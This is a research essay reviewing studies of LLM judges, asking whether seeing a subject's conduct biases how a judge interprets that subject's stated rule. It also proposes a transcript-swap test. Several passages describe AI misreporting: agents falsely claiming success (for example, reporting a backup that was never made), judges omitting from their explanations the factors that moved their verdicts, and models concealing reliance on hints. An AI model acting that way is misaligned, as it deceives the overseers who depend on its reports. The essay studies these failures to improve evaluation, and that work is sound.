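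Extra information in a judge's prompt sometimes barely changes its scores. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models describe silent animations of moving triangles. Three judges scored how much intention each description attributed to the shapes, from 0 to 5. The researchers then found that the judges' prompt contained an expected score, based on published averages for human viewers. They were comparing the models with those same averages, so the comparison was partly circular. They deleted the expected score and had the judges rescore the same descriptions, with 324 scores in each version. For clips in which one triangle persuades or deceives the other, the mean fell from 2.46 to 2.31. The medians did not change, and the models' average profile remained closest to the same human group. The judges could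 still see what each clip was meant to show, so the blinding was only partial.

### Can the judge's reasoning reveal the effect?

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings about consequences change a judge's verdicts. Three judges labeled the same 1,520 responses, ranging from harmless to openly dangerous, as safe or unsafe. The system prompt was either neutral or added one of three warnings: that low scores would get a model retrained, that low scores would get it shut down, or that high scores would get it deployed to millions of users. Over 18,240 judgments, the warnings mostly made the judges more lenient. On the two safety benchmarks, each judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Gupta and colleagues emphasize a 9.8-point drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on subtly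 harmful responses.

The direction of the change varied more than these averages suggest. In the full published results, the two safety benchmarks cover 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and warning. Of these, 46 shifted towards leniency, 16 shifted towards strictness and 10 did not shift. On a third benchmark, which covers general quality, the judges became stricter about refusals. Each judge evaluated each response only once per condition, and the R1 model ran at a temperature that lets its answers vary, so part of its 9.8-point drop could be noise.

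Gupta and colleagues also report that when R1 was given the warnings, none of its 4,560 reasoning traces mentioned them. This result comes from a keyword search of one judge's reasoning, which could have missed paraphrases. The keywords included everyday words such as "consequence" and "production". Some of these should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of zero suggests the search may not have worked as intended.

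In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) found that judges often, but not always, left the labels that influenced their verdicts out of their justifications. They attached made-up labels to pairs of fixed answers and tested six judges. Labelling one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025 moved many verdicts towards the "newer" answer. On 100 pairs of factual answers, four judges never mentioned the dates, while Gemma-3-27B mentioned them in 46% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 57%. On creative writing, no judge mentioned them in more than 5% of cases, even though swapping the dates changed how often Claude-3-Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points. An explanation that cites the subject's conduct while interpreting the rule is therefore a warning sign, but the conduct may affect the interpretation even when the explanation doesn't cite it.

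### Neighboring rules and past cases

Liao and colleagues also kept the item fixed and showed judges each rule either alone or with the other 56. Across six judges and 500 scenarios, verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, depending on the judge. However, a judge that saw all 57 rules also had to give 57 verdicts in one response, so the workload may explain some of its leniency.

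Their experiment also shows why internal consistency proves little. Within a single response, the judges' overall verdict almost always agreed with their own rule-by-rule verdicts. Conflicts appeared only when Liao and colleagues compared that response with verdicts from separate calls. In a joint call, a judge can likewise make its reading and verdict agree by adjusting the reading.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to swapping transcripts. Seven models approved or denied 65 refund, warranty and claim requests under nine public policies, such as Airbnb's. The researchers chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided differently from run to run. They showed each request alongside three near-copies presented as past cases, and changed either the facts of those cases or their recorded decisions.

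A guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't function but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek approved this request in three of six runs when it saw no past cases. When it saw the same policy and request with three weak claims without decisions, one of them about a shower head that sprayed slightly sideways, it approved the request every time. One of its explanations was that the amenity was not functioning. When it saw three strong claims, such as a stay with no running water, it never approved the request and called the problem a minor inconvenience.

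All six Claude and GPT models also showed this contrast effect, approving requests 13 to 41 percentage points less often next to strong cases than next to weak ones. Recorded decisions generally had the opposite effect, pulling the models' verdicts towards them. Changing the three decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points, and three of the smaller Claude and GPT models also moved towards the recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues found no such pull in the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In one version of the experiment, Sol moved away from the recorded decisions.

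The facts of the past cases correspond to the situations in a transcript, and the recorded decisions correspond to what the subject did. The distinction matters because contamination comes from the subject's actions. A judge that has just seen a gap of 1.5 stars may find a gap of half a star unimpressive whatever the shopper bought, which is a context effect that the shopper's behavior didn't cause. But if the shopper's purchases work like recorded decisions, a run of expensive purchases would make the judge read more charitably and be more willing to accept the next one.

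On this evidence, the largest models may be less prone to contamination than smaller ones but just as sensitive to the situations in a transcript. The analogy is limited because the past decisions came from an organization applying its own policy, which gives a judge some reason to defer to them. A subject suspected of breaking its rule has less claim to deference, although it did write the rule. Yao and colleagues also deliberately chose close calls, so the effects would be smaller in a transcript where most actions are clearly compliant or clearly not. The explanations about the hot water come from single runs, so they illustrate how the reading may have changed but don't prove that it did.

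### A transcript-swap test for stated rules

No published study appears to have run such an experiment on a subject's own stated rule. A direct test would give the judge the same rule with no transcript, with a transcript of the subject following it, or with a transcript of the subject breaking it. The judge would then write down how it interprets the rule, including any cutoff, instead of giving a verdict.

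A separate call would then apply each written reading to the same set of probe cases, which are situations that appear in none of the transcripts. If the reading is precise enough, a few lines of code can replace the call. Either one should receive only the reading and the probes. Because the probes stay the same, two readings that forbid different numbers of them must differ.

The following numbers are invented. Take the rule "I choose the cheaper item unless it is clearly worse" and 100 probes in which a shopper pays more for an item. The cheaper item's rating is lower by between 0 and just under 2.5 stars, in equal steps. Without a transcript, the judge writes that "clearly worse" means at least a full star lower, which forbids 40 of the purchases. With the violating transcript, it writes that 0.7 stars is enough, which forbids 28. If *F* is the share of probes that a reading forbids,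 then

$$\text{shift} = F_{\text{violating}} - F_{\text{none}} = 28\% - 40\% = -12 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This is a 12-point charitable shift. If the violating transcript had led the judge to forbid more than 40 purchases, the shift would have been condemning.

| Material attached to the rule (invented results) | Cutoff in the written reading | Probes forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 stars | 40 |
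| Product pairs only, purchases hidden | 0.9 stars | 36 |
| Compliant transcript | 0.9 stars | 36 |
| Violating transcript | 0.7 stars | 28 |

The extra condition with hidden purchases separates the effect of the situations from the effect of the actions. In this example, the product pairs alone move the reading by 4 points. The compliant transcript moves it no further, so the violations account for only 8 of the 12 points. The comparison requires both transcripts to use the same product pairs and differ only in what the shopper bought.

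The violations also have to be arguable if the test is to detect a shift toward excusing the shopper. If the shopper pays more when both items have the same rating, no plausible cutoff for "clearly worse" excuses the purchase. Purchases with a gap of 0.7 or 0.8 stars are more useful because they break the rule under the judge's original reading but would comply under a slightly looser one. Blatant violations are better for detecting a shift toward condemning the shopper, since they may lead the judge to read the rest of the rule more strictly.

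The size of the shift depends on the probes. If every gap were larger than 1.5 stars, none of the readings in the table would forbid anything, and the shift would be zero. A researcher should therefore choose the probes in advance and include many borderline cases. Counting the individual probes that change status also helps, because opposite changes can cancel out. In one version of Yao and colleagues' experiment, the average effect of recorded decisions on Claude Opus 5.5 was close to zero, but approving decisions raised its approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

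Every condition, including the one without a transcript, needs repeated runs because a 12-point difference between two single runs may be ordinary noise. The test also needs many rules. A thousand runs on one rule would measure the shift for that rule precisely but provide little evidence about others. Kapetanovic and colleagues' 192,000 calls were similarly limited because they covered only 20 texts.

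The reading a judge writes down may still not be the one it uses. Written explanations often omit what moved a verdict, and writing out a reading may make the judge more careful than it is in an ordinary joint call. A researcher can check this by showing the judge the rule, a transcript and a single probe, and asking only whether the probe breaks the rule. Each probe should get its own call, since asking for many verdicts at once might change them. If these direct verdicts shift by, say, 12 points while the written readings don't shift, the transcript is affecting the judge in a way that the readings don't capture.

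## Is the rule read to fit the actions or to condemn them?

In the invented results of the transcript-swap test, a violating transcript lowered the cutoff for "clearly worse" from 1.0 to 0.7 stars, which excused the shopper. The same change would count against a second shopper who says "I never buy a clearly worse item" and then takes the cheaper item in all ten of the original pairs. This rule forbids clearly worse items, so a lower cutoff adds violations.

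| Smallest gap that counts as "clearly worse" | Violations, first shopper ("I choose the cheaper item unless it is clearly worse") | Violations, second shopper ("I never buy a clearly worse item") |
|---|---|---|
| Two stars | 4 | 0 |
| One star | 3 | 1 |
| Half a star | 2 | 2 |
| Any lower rating | 1 | 3 |

A judge that uses the same cutoff for both shoppers is not contaminated, but its choice of cutoff determines which of them looks more honest. The first shopper has three times as many violations as the second with a cutoff of a full star, but only a third as many if any lower rating counts.

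### How the rule's form sets the direction

An action breaks a rule if the prohibition covers it and no exception does. If $P$ is the set of actions that the prohibition covers and $E$ is the set that the exceptions cover, the violations are

$$V = P \setminus E,$$

meaning everything in $P$ that is not also in $E$. A broad reading enlarges $P$ when it applies to the prohibition and $E$ when it applies to the exception, which is why judges' general preference for broad readings can either condemn or excuse.

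Many rules contain both words that determine when a duty applies and words that determine what satisfies it. An agent might say, "I back up the file before I edit it". If the judge reads "edit" broadly enough to include renaming a file, the duty applies more often and the agent has more chances to break it. If the judge reads "back up" broadly enough to include the program's undo history, the agent complies more easily.

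The word "unless" is also ambiguous. The first shopper's rule can be read as permitting the shopper to buy the more expensive item when the cheaper one is clearly worse, or as promising that the shopper will. The counts for the first shopper assume the rule only gives permission. If it is a promise, a shopper who states it and always buys the cheaper item breaks it once if "clearly worse" means a full star lower, and three times if any lower rating counts. A broader exception then produces more violations, because the shopper is forbidden to buy the cheaper item whenever the exception applies.

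Weng and colleagues recorded a case in which a judge seems to have done something similar. An agent had retrieved and paraphrased text from a public health website, which human annotators labeled safe. DeepSeek-V3.2 also labeled it safe on all three runs with the original policy. When the policy put the exception for verified authorization first, the judge labeled the same conduct unsafe, on the grounds that the agent had republished copyrighted content without checking for authorization. The clause was about private information, but the judge stretched it to cover a public web page. The agent's actions didn't change, so they can't have caused the new verdict, but the judge's explanation is an example of reading a rule to condemn the actions.

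### Evidence of leniency

Most of the evidence on leniency concerns verdicts rather than how judges interpret rules. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives an early estimate. Its judges compared answers to 400 trivia questions with reference answers and marked each one correct or incorrect. The estimate assumes that a judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise marks the answer "correct" with probability $P_+$. A $P_+$ above 0.5 indicates leniency. The last two columns below follow from $P_c$ and $P_+$.

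| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Llama2-70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.3% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

GPT-4's leniency of 0.69 applies only to the 13% of cases left over after $P_c$, so it had little practical effect. JudgeLM-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, tended to be too strict. The better judges were most lenient where the standard was loosest. GPT-4 caught 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of answers that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" without his number. Accepting "Edward" for "Edward VI" is a generous reading of what counts as correct, and the closest these results come to a charitable reading of a rule.

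*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 newer judges on 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers. People had labeled 43% of the recordings as successes and 57% as failures. Across all judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one, and for the strongest judges by about two to one. The larger number of failures in the sample explains only part of this, since a judge with equal error rates on successes and failures would produce a ratio of about 1.3 to one. A smaller group of judges was strict. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 87.2% of the failures but accepted only 80.9% of the successes, whereas GPT-4o caught 69.0% and accepted 96.8%.

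Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to judges believing the agent's own account, especially when a failed run ends with a claim of success. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions from the prompt changed 22.7% of verdicts, while rerunning the same judge at a higher temperature changed 6% to 9%. Judges therefore rely heavily on the text, but this doesn't show that they trust it too much. Accuracy also fell by 7.2 points without the text, so most of it must have been useful. Deleting only the closing claim of success would be a cleaner test.

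A judge that accepts a false claim has made a factual error, but it may have interpreted the instruction correctly. In a study of stated rules, the violation rate would not distinguish this error from a misreading of the rule. For example, if an agent promises a backup, makes none and then reports "backup complete", a judge could pass it even while applying the strictest reading of "backup".

Some leniency depends on where the judge sets its threshold. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of chart-drawing code, measured how often they rejected faulty chart edits. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 64.0% to 84.3% when the prompt included four worked examples, and GPT-5.2's rose from 69.6% to 82.5%. The average gain over five judges was 8 points, and one judge didn't improve.

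The direction of error also depends on the judge. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and the Qatari model Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged compliant answers, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by at least 14 to 1 without examples and by about 5 to 1 with them. Its safety filter also kept it from judging many of the violating answers, so its figures may not represent the full set.

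### Evidence of severity

A rule can become stricter than its source before a judge sees any behavior. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 short rules from documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They wrote test prompts for rules that an AI system could break in a single response, and a judge decided whether each model's responses complied. A domain expert compared 56 of the extracted rules with the original passages and rated 53 of them faithful. But according to the expert's notes, some of those 53 had lost a qualifying clause. One prohibition, for example, had lost its exemption for cases where compliance would enable a more severe harm. A judge given the shortened rule may score a model as non-compliant for correctly using the exemption.

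Dropping a qualifier from a rule can raise or lower the number of measured violations. Rhodes and Singer conclude that it only inflates the number, which is true of lost exemptions but not of all qualifiers. At a full-star cutoff, dropping "unless it is clearly worse" from the first shopper's rule raises the count from 3 to 4, but dropping only "clearly" lowers it from 3 to 1, because "clearly" limits the exception. The size of the effect in BMMS is unknown, because the judge received the original excerpt with the shortened rule and could sometimes have detected the missing clause.

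Rhodes and Singer also measured how much the violation rate depends on the judge. They gave stored responses to two further judges, with the prompts unchanged. The test that matters most here covers GPT-4o's compliance with rules that OpenAI's own specification marks as hard constraints. On the same 40 test prompts, the three judges gave these rates:

| Judge | Violations out of 40 | Violation rate |
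|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9 | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (main judge) | 14 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 42.5% |

With only 40 prompts, each of these rates is an imprecise estimate of GPT-4o's behavior. The differences between judges are easier to interpret because all three judged the same responses. Under every judge, GPT-4o did worse on its developer's specification than two Claude models did on theirs, where the Claude models' rates ranged from 0% to 7.4%. So changing the judge may change the rates without changing which model does worse.

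If the judges differed only in being uniformly stricter or more lenient, each replacement judge would have moved every model's compliance score in the same direction. GPT-5.4 lowered all seven scores, but Gemini 3.7 Flash raised six and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rhodes and Singer note that the judges agreed least about that model's responses and suggest that more of its responses were borderline. A judge that reads the same rule differently for different models could also produce this pattern, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

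The ignored exemption has a parallel in criminal law, where an act that fits the definition of a crime may still be lawful, for example in self-defense. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases that differ in one decisive condition, so that the charge holds in one case and fails in the other. Some models returned a guilty verdict for both. Adjusting the models' internal states enough to correct the false verdicts also weakened their support for the correct guilty verdicts, so making a judge more lenient is easier than making it detect the exemption.

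The wording of the task can even switch a model from leaning toward acquittal to leaning toward conviction. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, compared several prompts on the same criminal cases, using small open models. With a plain prompt, the model convicted 30% of the innocent defendants and acquitted 70% of the guilty ones. When it had to extract the elements of the crime and then work through offense, justification and personal responsibility, it convicted 53% of the innocent and acquitted 4% of the guilty. Adding a defense lawyer, played by the same model, changed these figures to 11% and 34%. Jeong and Lee blame the wrongful convictions on case descriptions that take the prosecution's side, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the plain prompt used the same descriptions and mostly led to acquittals.

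A single judge can also make both kinds of error. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated 318 customer-service conversations in which the agent sometimes followed an altered guideline, and asked judges to find the violations. They sorted GPT-5's errors by hand. Of 208 errors on compliant turns, 25 came from reading the guideline too strictly, such as demanding exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase. Of 256 errors on violating turns, 41 came from accepting a substitute that didn't satisfy the guideline, such as continuing the conversation when the agent should have transferred the caller to a human. The most common error in both groups was applying the wrong guideline.

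Yang and colleagues describe these as opposite failures, too strict on compliant turns and too loose on violating ones. The contrast is partly built in, because any error on a compliant turn is too strict and any error on a violating turn is too loose. Yang and colleagues also selected violations that another model had failed to detect, which makes the judge look more lenient than it would on ordinary conversations. A test for contamination would compare verdicts on one guideline across conversations and check whether the judge demanded exact wording from one agent but accepted a rough equivalent from another.

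In other settings, the judge's severity accounts for most of the result. In *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a judge checked a flight-booking assistant against four policies and flagged 77% of cases, while human annotators flagged 20%.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) recounts an experiment from *Judge AI* (2026) in which GPT decided versions of a war-crimes case that varied the precedent and how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed. GPT's decisions followed the precedent and were not affected by the portrayal, whereas professional human judges did respond to such nonlegal factors. This is some evidence against a general tendency to read rules more harshly for unsympathetic subjects. However, a precedent gives a judge much more guidance than a one-line rule about "clearly worse" items, and a sympathetic portrayal is different from a record of breaking the rule.

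### When classifiers apply different standards

Two judges can disagree in a consistent direction without either being contaminated. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, studied whether AI models admit to using hints. Twelve open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Young collected 10,276 reasoning traces from cases in which the model had switched to the hinted answer, and had three classifiers decide whether each trace was "faithful", meaning that it acknowledged the hint.

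The first classifier searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and rated 74.4% of the traces faithful. The second sent the traces that matched no pattern to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, rated 69.7% of them faithful.

The gap was largest for sycophancy hints, in which someone offers an opinion about the answer. The second classifier rated 97.3% of these traces faithful, and Sonnet rated 53.9% faithful. Only the second classifier detected an acknowledgment in 883 cases, and only Sonnet did in 2. Agreement between the two was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06.

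The main reason is that the classifiers applied different standards. The text patterns detect whether a trace mentions the hint. Young intended Sonnet to decide whether the trace presents the hint as a reason for the answer, which Young calls dependence. If a model writes "the professor suggests B, but I'll work it out myself" and then answers B, its trace passes the first standard but fails the second, because the model mentioned the hint without admitting that it relied on it.

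If Sonnet were only applying a stricter version of the same test, every trace it accepted would also pass the looser one. The 883-to-2 split nearly fits this. But for hints hidden in metadata, Sonnet alone accepted 297 traces and the second classifier alone accepted 151, so a difference in strictness can't explain all of the disagreement. The patterns may have missed some ways of referring to metadata.

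None of this is evidence of contamination. For that, Young would have had to show one classifier switching from mention to dependence because of what the model under study had done. But the results do show how much such a switch could change the violation rate. Suppose a model's stated rule is "I say so when a hint influences me". On the sycophancy traces, reading "say so" as mention gives a violation rate of about 3%, and reading it as dependence gives about 46%. A judge that used the first reading for one model and the second for another could report very different violation rates for two models that behave identically.

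Changing the standard also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the second classifier and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. In BMMS the ranking hardly changed. The judges there used the same prompt and written rule, which may be why they differed mostly in severity.

### Can a charitable reading be correct?

A defender of the joint call can argue that behavior is evidence of what a person means by a rule. Philosophers of language call a general form of this idea the principle of charity, which means preferring the interpretation that makes the speaker reasonable when the words allow more than one.

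A judge that interprets a rule to fit the conduct can still find violations. The usual reply that it cannot is strictly true only if the judge can stretch the words without limit. Even on the most charitable literal reading, the first shopper's purchase at equal ratings is a violation at any cutoff, and a judge that respects the word "clearly" would probably also object to paying more over a gap of 0.2 stars. But a charitable reading removes the violations that depend on interpretation, and a researcher hardly needs a judge to find the others.

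A small calculation shows where the circularity comes in. Suppose the judge considers two readings equally likely before it sees the purchases: the full-star reading, under which the first shopper has 3 violations, and the any-lower-rating reading, under which the shopper has 1. Suppose it also assumes that a shopper keeps to the intended rule with probability $c$ on each purchase. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the ten purchases are

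$$\frac{\Pr(\text{any lower rating} \mid \text{purchases})}{\Pr(\text{full star} \mid \text{purchases})} = \frac{c^{9}(1-c)}{c^{7}(1-c)^{3}} = \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{2}.$$

If the judge expects 90% compliance, the odds are 81 to 1 in favor of the charitable reading. At 50%, the purchases favor neither reading. At 30%, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favor of the reading that condemns the shopper. Two judges can therefore reach opposite readings from the same purchases by the same reasoning, because they start with different assumptions about how often the shopper complies, which is the quantity the study is supposed to measure.

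Evidence from other conduct can be less circular. A researcher could infer the shopper's cutoff from one set of purchases, then count violations in a different set. The shopper could break a cutoff set this way, but the count would measure consistency over time. Someone who claims to be thrifty but is always extravagant would get a generous cutoff from the first set and satisfy it in the second, so the method would miss the hypocrisy.

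A rule's purpose can also justify a charitable reading. In one scenario from Nunes and colleagues, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions. A blind man who brings his well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but doesn't defeat its purpose. Excusing him is charitable, but it doesn't require assuming that he usually obeys rules. The scenario states the rule's purpose, though, and a subject's one-line rule often doesn't. A judge that has to guess the purpose may infer it from the transcript, which again lets the actions influence how it reads the rule.

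### Do literal and purposive readings set bounds?

If nobody can say which reading is right, a report could give a range of failure rates. One argument for this is that a literal judge passes anything the words don't forbid, so its failure rate is a lower bound on the true rate. A purposive judge, which goes by the aim of the rule, also fails conduct that defeats the aim without breaking the words, so its rate is an upper bound.

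Nunes and colleagues' restaurant scenario shows why this doesn't hold in general. It has four visitors: one with an unruly dog, one with a guide dog, one with a naughty pet monkey and one with no animal. The monkey defeats the rule's purpose without breaking its wording, the reverse of the guide dog. A literal judge flags the unruly dog and the guide dog, while a purposive judge flags the unruly dog and the monkey. Both report a violation rate of 50%, although they disagree about two of the four visitors.

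Let $b$ be the number of actions that break both the rule's wording and its purpose, $t$ the number that break only the wording, and $p$ the number that break only the purpose. The literal count is $b + t$ and the purposive count is $b + p$, so the literal count is lower only if $t$ is smaller than $p$. When a rule has exceptions, the literal count tends to be higher. If the first shopper's aim is good value, a purposive judge might accept any real drop in quality as a reason to pay more and count 1 violation, while a literal judge with a full-star cutoff counts 3. The second shopper's rule is a plain prohibition, and there the purposive judge counts 3 and the literal judge counts 1, so the argument works.

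BMMS makes the opposite argument about bounds. If a judge enforces a prohibition without its exemption, the literal count is too high, so Rhodes and Singer treat it as an upper limit. Each argument is sound for the type of rule its proponents had in mind. A study in which subjects write their own rules will contain both types, so no single judge can provide a lower bound for every rule.

Comparing verdicts action by action gives a safer range. The actions that both judges flag give a minimum of $b$, and the actions that at least one of them flags give a maximum of $b + t + p$. In the restaurant, that is 1 to 3 visitors out of 4, or 25% to 75%. The range is wide because the two readings disagree on two of the four visitors. It contains the true rate as long as the correct standard matches the two readings wherever they agree.

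This also assumes that the judges apply their readings without error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a judge with constant error rates overestimates low scores and underestimates high ones. The same arithmetic applies to violations. If $v$ is the true violation rate under a given reading, $s$ is the share of violations the judge catches and $f$ is the share of compliant actions it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

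$$\hat{v} = s\,v + f\,(1 - v).$$

A judge that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant actions will report a violation rate of 12.5% for a subject whose true rate is 10%, and 35% for a subject whose true rate is 40%. It overstates the first subject's rate and understates the second's, even though it reads the rule the same way for both.

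## Do instructions and prompt order change how the rule is read?

The cutoff for "clearly worse" can decide which of two shoppers looks more honest, so a researcher has reason to control it. The simplest ways to try are to tell the judge how to interpret the rule or to swap the order of the rule and the transcript in the prompt. With either method, the judge still sees the rule and the transcript in the same call.

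### Naming an interpretive strategy

He et al. directly tested instructions about how to interpret rules. They rewrote principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude as 56 rules, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", and had five open-weight models judge whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied. Some prompts also named one of 12 interpretive strategies, adapted from the canons that courts use to read statutes. Under the "Narrow" strategy, the judge should apply the words as written, using their dictionary meanings, without guessing at a purpose. Under "Broad", it should consider what a reasonable designer of the rule would have wanted to achieve.

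The measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy. If a share $p$ of the judges find that a reply complies, the entropy is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With five judges, the entropy of their verdicts is 0 bits when they all agree, 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when they split three to two. He and colleagues averaged this entropy over conversations.

Without a named strategy, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. The panel split in 94% of conversations over a rule that replies must clearly recognize a right to equality. Some of this disagreement may be about scope, because many conversations have nothing to do with equality, and a judge has to decide whether a reply that doesn't mention it complies.

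He and colleagues identified each judge's default by taking the conversations where Narrow and Broad led it to opposite verdicts and checking which one matched its uninstructed verdict. The judges leaned towards broad readings overall, but the lean depended on the rule. Broad readings dominated for a rule about supporting life, liberty and personal security, while most judges leaned narrow on a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions. Leaving out the strategy therefore doesn't produce a neutral reading.

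He and colleagues then tested all 12 strategies on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement.

| Rule (shortened) | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
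| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Demonstrate caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Averaged over the five rules, entropy fell from 0.67 to 0.58 with Narrow and 0.59 with Broad. These nearly opposite strategies helped about equally, which suggests that much of the gain comes from giving all the judges the same instruction, whatever it is. The last column shows a larger drop, but no single strategy was best for every rule, and a researcher with a new rule wouldn't know which one to pick.

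An instruction can also make judges disagree about cases on which they had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, all but one of the strategies raised disagreement more, on average, in a conversation where the panel had been unanimous than they lowered it in one where the panel had split. Total disagreement still fell, because the panel had split in 86% of the conversations.

Judges can agree on a reading that isn't what the subject meant. Entropy is zero whether all five judges find a violation or all five find none. In a second experiment, He and colleagues had a small model rewrite rules so that different strategies would produce the same verdict. The model turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity into one that requires an original song or rhyme promoting good behavior. Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but six of seven human annotators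 found that the rule's meaning had changed significantly, and the seventh was unsure. Likewise, an instruction to use a full-star cutoff could make every judge apply the same wrong cutoff to a shopper who meant half a star.

Some judges barely respond to the strategy. When He and colleagues gave the different strategies to a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, its verdicts on the equality rule were almost always the same (an entropy of at most 0.03). The five judges disagreed with one another most on this rule, so the choice of judge mattered much more here than Qwen's instructions did.

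None of this measures contamination, because He and colleagues didn't pair a rule with two versions of a conversation that differed only in the reply.

### Four instructions for a joint call

A researcher worried about contamination could tell the judge to read the rule literally, read it charitably, state its reading before giving a verdict, or ignore the behavior while interpreting the rule.

The Narrow strategy is the closest test of a literal instruction, and its effect ranged from almost nothing to a clear drop in disagreement. Judges differ in how literally they read rules by default. Han and Kim wrote 36 cases in which a client indirectly signals a situation that the rule exempts, for example by hinting that they want advice when the exemption covers clients who have asked for it. Between 43% and 92% of verdicts matched the literal reading, depending on the judge and the language of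 the rule. But even if a judge followed a literal instruction perfectly, the transcript could still influence its choice among the cutoffs that fit the words "clearly worse".

An instruction to read the rule charitably requires contamination, because the judge has to look at the actions to know which reading would excuse them. Its one advantage is that the direction of the error is known. If the judge keeps to the rule's wording and picks the cutoff most favorable to the first shopper, half a star, the two remaining violations would also be violations at the stricter cutoffs, so the researcher could report that count as a minimum. No published experiment appears to test whether judges can follow such an instruction without also stretching the rule's wording.

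Asking a judge to state its reading of the rule before its verdict makes that reading visible. *AdaGuard* (2026), a method for checking messages against policies, uses a similar format. The model analyzes the message before explaining any of the policies. For each policy, it explains the policy and whether the message complies, and then gives a verdict.

Moving that explanation to the top wouldn't blind the judge either. A language model generates each word from everything before it, including the whole prompt. Even if the judge writes its reading of the rule first, it has already seen the shopper's actions, and it may write "half a star" because that reading excuses the shopper. To keep the actions from influencing the reading, the researcher has to leave them out of the prompt and ask for the reading in a separate call.

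Explaining a verdict before giving it seems to make judges more consistent. When Han and Kim's judges gave a rationale first, agreement between models from different companies rose from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.78 with English rules, and from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent, although a few of the strongest models held steady or improved slightly on hard comparisons. However, these explanations were general, and judges can become more consistent while making the same contaminated reading every time.

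Judges don't always follow what they write when they give a verdict, either. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then decided whether it was true. GPT-5.6 Terra gave one-sided verdicts on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33. These numbers cover only the judges' errors, so they can't be used to work out how many errors the lists prevented. They are still another reason to doubt that a judge applies the reading it writes down. The researcher can catch a mismatch by applying the stated cutoff to the ratings.

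The instruction to ignore the behavior while interpreting the rule is the most direct of the four, and probably the hardest to follow, because the judge needs that behavior a moment later to reach a verdict. Judges are often affected even by material they don't need at all. The warning that Kapetanovic and colleagues added about earlier judgments worked for labels but not for numerical scores. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), adding an image changed the judges' labels even though the prompt told them to disregard it. Misleading images changed about as many labels as accurate ones, and neither kind reliably moved the labels toward what the image showed. If a transcript that the judge is supposed to ignore has the same effect, it would make readings of the rule less stable without making them consistently charitable or condemning.

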